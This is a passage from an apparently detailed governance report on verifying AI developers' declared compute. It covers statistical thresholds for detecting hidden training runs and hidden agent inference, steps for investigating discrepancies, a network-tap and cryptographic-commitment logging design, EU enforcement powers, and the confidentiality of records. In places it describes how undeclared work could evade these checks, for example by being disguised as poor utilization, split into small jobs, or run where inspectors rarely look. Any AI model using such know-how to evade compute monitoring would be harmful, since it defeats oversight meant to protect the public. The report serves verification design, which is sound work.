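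An honest developer can have a growing residual too, perhaps because it always underestimates how many chip-hours it loses to restarts. A long series of residuals in the same direction is good evidence that something is wrong with the accounts, but it doesn't show what.

### The same bounds as inference

Hidden chip-hours could also run models that the developer has already trained. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a figure Baker and colleagues use, so a model with 70 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

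An H100 at its 8-bit peak could therefore generate about 14,000 tokens a second, but real services are much slower. The table is based on the assumptions that each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second and that each AI agent (a program that uses a model to work through tasks) continuously generates 50 tokens a second. One chip can then run 20 agents.

| Record and its error | Hidden chips, working all year | Tokens in the year | Agents running in parallel |
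|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, 1% | 3,300 | 100 trillion | 66,000 |
| Metered load, 5% | 16,400 | 520 trillion | 330,000 |
| Images, factor of 1.4 | 137,000 | 4,300 trillion | 2.7 million |

For a site with one million H100e, all of these numbers would be ten times higher, so about 660,000 agents could stay hidden even from a check of the logs.

These are rough estimates, because speed depends on the model, the length of the text and how many requests a chip handles at once. Agents that read long documents would also use computing that the table leaves out. A model with ten times as many active parameters might support only a tenth as many agents, or fewer if it didn't fit well on the chips.

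Hidden inference can be harder to find than a hidden training run of the same total size, because the developer can stop and restart it at any time and spread it over many small groups of chips. A rule that limits only training wouldn't cover inference, but using inference to run AI agents that do AI research could matter as much as an undeclared training run.

### What an alarm means when cheating is rare

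Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false if few developers are hiding work. Suppose an overseer checks declarations from 1,000 developers, 20 of whom have hidden just enough work to be caught 95% of the time. The test catches 19 of them. It also raises false alarms for 49 of the 980 honest developers, so 19 of the 68 alarms, or 28%, are genuine.

If one developer in ten were cheating, 68% of alarms would be genuine. Sandia National Laboratories similarly notes that in nuclear accounts it is unrealistic to assume that normal and abnormal balances are equally likely.

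A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. One with the same error rates, applied to the 68 developers, would flag about 18 of the cheats and two or three of the honest ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms would be genuine. A second test that relied on the same wrong PUE would repeat most of the false alarms.

If the residual is above 5σ, the overseer can be confident that the two sets of figures differ, but not that the developer lied. In theory, an honest developer has less than one chance in three million of a residual that large, but one could easily come from a mistake the standard error doesn't cover, such as a duplicate invoice or an affiliate's contract that nobody mentioned.

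A clean result is also weaker evidence against small runs. If 2% of developers were each hiding 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer that passed the test with 1% logs would have about a 0.1% chance of being one of them. If they were each hiding only 10^25 FLOP, that chance would still be 1.6%.

These calculations assume that the overseer knows the standard error, but it has to estimate that too. If it assumed 1% when the true error was 2%, about 21% of honest developers would trigger a false alarm instead of 5%. Bonner and colleagues simulated this kind of uncertainty for a nuclear plant. For one pattern of loss, the detection rate of a simple cumulative total ranged from 11% to 92%, while that of the paired running totals stayed at 96% or above.

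### How much uncertainty is tolerable

The overseer must use judgment to choose the error rates. Burr and colleagues report that nuclear accounting systems typically raise an alarm at two to three standard errors. At three standard errors, about one honest developer in 740 would face a false alarm, but the smallest detectable amount with 1% logs would rise from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the overseer accepted false alarms for one honest developer in five, the smallest detectable amount would fall to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

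Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of the IAEA's methods. He argues that the usual standard, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, is too lax for plutonium. He compares nuclear safeguards with airport security, where people accept more false alarms because the danger is so great. But false alarms can do harm in AI verification too, since each one may require a developer to reveal sensitive records to prove its innocence.

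The size of the run the overseer is looking for matters just as much. To reliably detect a single run of 10^25 FLOP by the example developer, the overseer would need a total error below 0.28%. If the developer had one million H100s, the error would have to be below 0.028%, which seems unachievable. But if a rule covered only runs of 10^27 FLOP, an error of 2.8% would be enough even with one million H100s.

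The IAEA couldn't detect a loss of 8 kg at large plants, so it once used a looser goal based on the accuracy that inspectors could realistically achieve. Lyman reports that it had apparently dropped this goal by 1991. This left the IAEA with its 8 kg target but no better way to meet it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by setting a limit of 10^25 FLOP and assuming that the records can enforce it.

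Governments faced a similar choice when negotiating a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s. Seismic sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections would be necessary. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a seismological finding. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

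Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how useful it would be depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the risk of getting caught.

Daley expects a similar argument over limits on AI training. An opponent could truthfully say that satellite images might miss 150 undeclared runs a year, and a supporter could say that good logs would miss fewer than four. Daley also warns that demands for more certainty lead to more intrusive monitoring, which makes developers and governments more worried about espionage and less willing to share records.

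A verification system can start with modest requirements and become stricter. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. Test-ban monitoring now uses about 300 sensor stations, and Baker knows of no clear violation of a test-ban treaty. For AI, an overseer could begin with yearly chip counts and electricity data, measure their errors in practice, and then decide whether it needs detailed logs.

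The final table uses a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, and gives the total hidden computing in a year, whether in one run or several. For chip counts and satellite images, it assumes that the extra chips run all year at the example developer's speed.

| Record | Standard error | Smallest detectable amount, 100,000 H100s | Smallest detectable amount, one million H100e | Main blind spot |
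|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1% (assumed) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | What the counted chips were doing |
| Usage logs, declared work known exactly | 1% (assumed) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips the logs don't cover; false entries |
| Usage logs, throughput known to within 10% | 10% (assumed) | 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | Hidden work disguised as poor utilization |
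| Metered load | 5% (assumed) | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | Power generated on site; a wrong chip type |
| Satellite images | 80% within a factor of 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP | Undeclared use of declared chips; sites nobody has found |

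## Investigating a discrepancy

A residual large enough to raise an alarm can still have an innocent explanation. The overseer should therefore start with checks that cost little and reveal little of the developer's confidential information, and use more intrusive ones only if the gap remains.

Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s owns all of them. Its suppliers' records imply 876 million chip-hours for the year, but the declared work accounts for only 780 million. The other 96 million would be enough for 12 runs of 10^25 FLOP.

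### The order of work

The times in the table are rough estimates. The cost of re-running work uses the earlier rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

| Step | Cost | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck units and dates | A day or two for one analyst | Server-hours read as chip-hours, duplicate invoices, wrong start dates |
| Ask the developer | A few weeks of waiting | Work the developer left out by mistake |
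| Obtain suppliers' documents | Weeks, plus legal authority or the developer's consent | How many chips arrived, when, and who rented them |
| Inspect usage logs | Weeks of specialist work, and a close view of the developer's business | When each cluster was busy, and how large its jobs were |
| Visit the site | Several days for a small team | Whether the chips are there and running |
| Re-run sampled workloads | About $22,000 to repeat 0.1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP, plus a secure cluster | Whether a job was what the developer says it was |

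Before contacting the developer, the overseer should ask cloud providers and utilities to preserve their records, because they may otherwise delete detailed logs before the overseer needs them.

Baker and colleagues also make a request for clarification the first step. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of technical experts for this, so that governments can clear up a misunderstanding without accusing each other. The developer's answer should name clusters and dates, for example by saying that one building was idle from 3 to 21 March. An overseer can't test a claim that "some chips were idle".

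If the answer doesn't resolve the discrepancy, the overseer can check the suspicious site more often and more closely than it could check every site. Nuclear inspectors can similarly make a plant repeat its whole physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. The risk of a similar expense also gives developers a reason to keep accurate records.

During a site visit, the overseer can interview staff separately and compare their answers. An undeclared run on a known cluster would involve the researchers who worked on it, the managers who ordered it and probably some of the people who operate the cluster. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well interviews would work, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie.

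In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the overseer demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. For the example developer, each day of a full pause would waste about $6.6 million of computing at rental prices, so a pause makes sense only if the suspected work could do serious harm within days. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for findings that remain ambiguous, so that a developer can't commit a large violation through a series of small ones that are each hard to prove.

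### Innocent explanations and how to test them

The developer could reach a gap of 96 million chip-hours without hiding anything. The table gives an invented example of each common cause.

| Cause | Example | Chip-hours (millions) | Record that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | 2,000 chips in a warehouse all year | 17.5 | Warehouse receipts and a count by serial number |
| Late installation | 10,000 chips that started two months late | 14.6 | The installer's test reports; interval meter data |
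| Idle reserve | 3,000 spare chips kept for breakdowns | 26.3 | Power readings for those racks |
| Subleased capacity | 3,000 chips rented out for six months | 13.1 | The tenant's contract and payments |
| Failed runs | 8,000 chips for 30 days | 5.8 | Saved copies of the unfinished model; cluster logs |
| Small experiments | 2,000 chips all year | 17.5 | Job records; re-running a sample |
| Non-AI servers | 2 MW of storage servers on the same meter | 14.2 | Equipment list; a separate meter |

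The last row matters only if the residual comes from electricity data. The other six rows add up to almost 95 million chip-hours, which would explain nearly the whole gap.

Some of these claims are easy to check. When 10,000 H100s start work, a site's load should rise by about 15 MW, so the meter should show roughly when they started. It is harder to check that the 3,000 spare chips were idle, because running them would have added only about 2% to the site's annual energy use, too little for the main meter to detect reliably. The overseer would need readings from the racks.

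A statement that missing chips are in a warehouse, like the one Nvidia made about Megaspeed, is weak evidence without a count. The overseer should count the chips, record their serial numbers and seal the boxes. It should also repeat the check, because the developer could install the chips the day after the count.

Failed runs and small experiments are the hardest explanations to confirm, because the chips were busy and outside records don't show why. If the overseer confirms the first four causes but not these two, 24.5 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for three runs of 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the alarm level of 14.4 million for a record with a 1% error, so the overseer would have to examine the work the chips were doing.

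### Sampling from committed logs

If a developer writes its job records after learning what the overseer suspects, it can tailor them to that suspicion. It can't do this if it has already committed to the records using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, because nobody can practically construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

In the simplest version, the developer or its cloud provider would compute a fingerprint of each day's logs and send it to the overseer, but keep the logs. Months later, the overseer could pick days at random and ask for the original logs. This needs only ordinary software and prevents later changes to the logs, but it doesn't stop a developer from recording false entries on the day.

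Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes to close that gap by taking the fingerprints from the network instead of the developer's own records. The system is meant for rival states and works as follows:

1. Devices called taps copy the data entering and leaving each group of AI servers. They send the overseer only fingerprints of it.
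2. The developer sees the same outgoing signal and recomputes the fingerprints, so it can check that the taps aren't leaking anything else.
3. The developer stores the data and writes a list of what each stretch of it was, such as an answer to a customer.
4. The overseer later picks fingerprints at random. The developer must enter the matching data into an isolated cluster of computers inside its own building.
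5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the fingerprints and repeat the declared computation. Only an agreed result, such as a pass or a list of suspicious fingerprints, leaves the room.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the developer has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the developer may have misdescribed the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Differing results from the three sets of computers also lead to an investigation.

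Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The developer would therefore have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed together. Random hardware faults are a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of operation. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 26 a year, and repeating the computation would usually identify them.

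The overseer can calculate how many chip-hours to check in the same way as when sampling chips by serial number. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 0.9% of the example developer's chip-hours, so a random sample of about 330 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. For the same chance at a site with one million H100s, the overseer would need to check about 3,300. That is far more practical than measuring the site's total computing to within 0.028%.

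This comparison assumes that the sample covers all the chips' time and that every check detects hidden work. Cankaya's taps don't guarantee either. They mainly monitor traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, so a training run that stayed inside the group could leave few fingerprints to sample. To monitor training, the overseer would have to put the taps around a much larger group of chips or on the very fast connections within a group. It would also have to work out whether the recorded jobs were enough to keep the chips busy, which again requires a good estimate of utilization.

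Cankaya's second option is a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Researchers have produced one for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds on one A100. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If a fleet of 200,000 chips answered 17 billion requests a day and every proof passed, the overseer could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Almost 5 million violations a day could still go undetected, as could any work that never entered the records.

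Several parts of the system exist, but the complete version is only a design:

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy network traffic | In commercial use; the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture its traffic |
| Hardware that fingerprints traffic at full speed | Research designs; Cankaya knows of no commercial product |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from traffic | A prototype on a programmable switch; no tamper-resistant version |
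| Exact re-running | Cankaya has shown it for a model with 4 billion parameters, using slow software |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work on small models, at high cost |
| The isolated cluster with three sets of computers | Designed; nuclear inspectors have simpler systems that return only a yes or no |

Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The draft does not describe what an investigation should involve after a failed check. A domestic regulator could start with the simple version, because cloud providers already write the logs.

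### Who can compel the evidence

As of late 2026, the European Commission has the strongest published powers over developers of general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows it to request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to source code.

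Both articles are about the developer, and neither mentions chip suppliers, utilities or cloud companies. The Commission could probably ask a developer for copies of its cloud and electricity bills if it needed them to check a duty such as notification. But the articles give it no obvious way to make the companies that issued the bills confirm that the copies are complete.

Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect premises and interview people. It applies to certain AI systems, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model, but not to the models themselves. An overseer checking a training run therefore couldn't count on using it to enter a data center.

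The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. They came a few weeks after several security incidents at large AI developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One group of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies received the safety and security requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. None of these accounts mentions a request to reconcile a developer's compute with outside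 records.

The requests were probably binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems, but Article 91 doesn't provide for voluntary requests. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

Sources differ on the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Mondaq gives €15 million or 3% of global turnover, while *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives €7.5 million or 1%. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 supports the higher figure.

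Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small and cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Reconciling one developer's records could take several specialists weeks.

In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California has laws on AI auditors. An auditor normally works from the records of the company it audits, and it can't order a utility or cloud provider to hand over records unless a law gives it powers over other companies. The White House accord of September 2026 and developers' pledges to accept embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) are voluntary. They could give outsiders a close view of a developer's internal logs, but they don't bind suppliers that haven't agreed to them.

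Financial auditors ask a client to authorize its bank to confirm the client's balances directly to the auditor. An AI auditor could ask a developer to authorize every cloud provider, chip supplier and utility in the same way. This would produce independent records without a new law, but only from companies the developer had named. To find any it left out, the overseer would need powers over the suppliers, like those the US Commerce Department has under export controls.

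### Confidentiality and misuse of the records

A full set of these records would be valuable to a competitor or a spy. Monthly chip counts reveal a developer's expansion plans, and the chip-hours of a new run can show that a model exists before its release. The location of a site's substation, backup generators and cooling equipment would help a saboteur. Re-running workloads may also require the developer to store customers' questions, which can include medical or other private information.

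The overseer could also misuse the records. It could leak them to a favored company, time an investigation to delay a rival's product, or threaten a pause to win an unrelated concession. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

As a safeguard, the overseer can keep each query narrow. For example, it might request one building's meter data for March instead of every site's data for the year. A developer could then try to hide work where the overseer seldom looks. This is risky if the overseer picks the building and month at random after the developer commits its logs, because the developer can't know in advance which logs to falsify.

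Under split custody, cloud providers would hold usage logs, utilities would hold meter data, and an independent auditor would hold the detailed declaration. A thief or a corrupt official would then get only some of the records. But nobody would see a pattern spread across several sources, such as small residuals at ten sites. To detect such patterns, the overseer could receive monthly totals while each holder keeps the details.

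Under a stricter approach, the auditor would combine the records and disclose only the residual and its standard error. For example, the auditor might report that 96 million chip-hours are unexplained, without revealing the developer's total. This protects honest developers well, but the overseer couldn't see whether the gap came from a duplicate invoice. The auditor could therefore release more detail, but only after an alarm and in stages, starting with the month and site where the gap is largest.

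Even a residual can leak information if the overseer requests it often enough. The overseer could compare the residual for a whole site with the residual for all but one building, and work out the residual for that building. Cankaya describes a related problem, in which an overseer's equipment deliberately causes faults, each revealing one bit of information. In both cases, the two sides could agree in advance on how many requests or faults to allow, and treat any more as suspicious.

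For customers' data, Baker and colleagues suggest storing it briefly, letting large customers keep their own logs, or storing only a small sample. The overseer would choose that sample using fingerprints of the data, without seeing the contents. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so the main objection to keeping the data is privacy.

None of these methods would reassure a developer that distrusts the government itself. A law would have to forbid the overseer from using the records for anything except checking declarations, and let developers challenge a request in court. A challenge could take months, so suppliers should have to preserve the records while the court decides.
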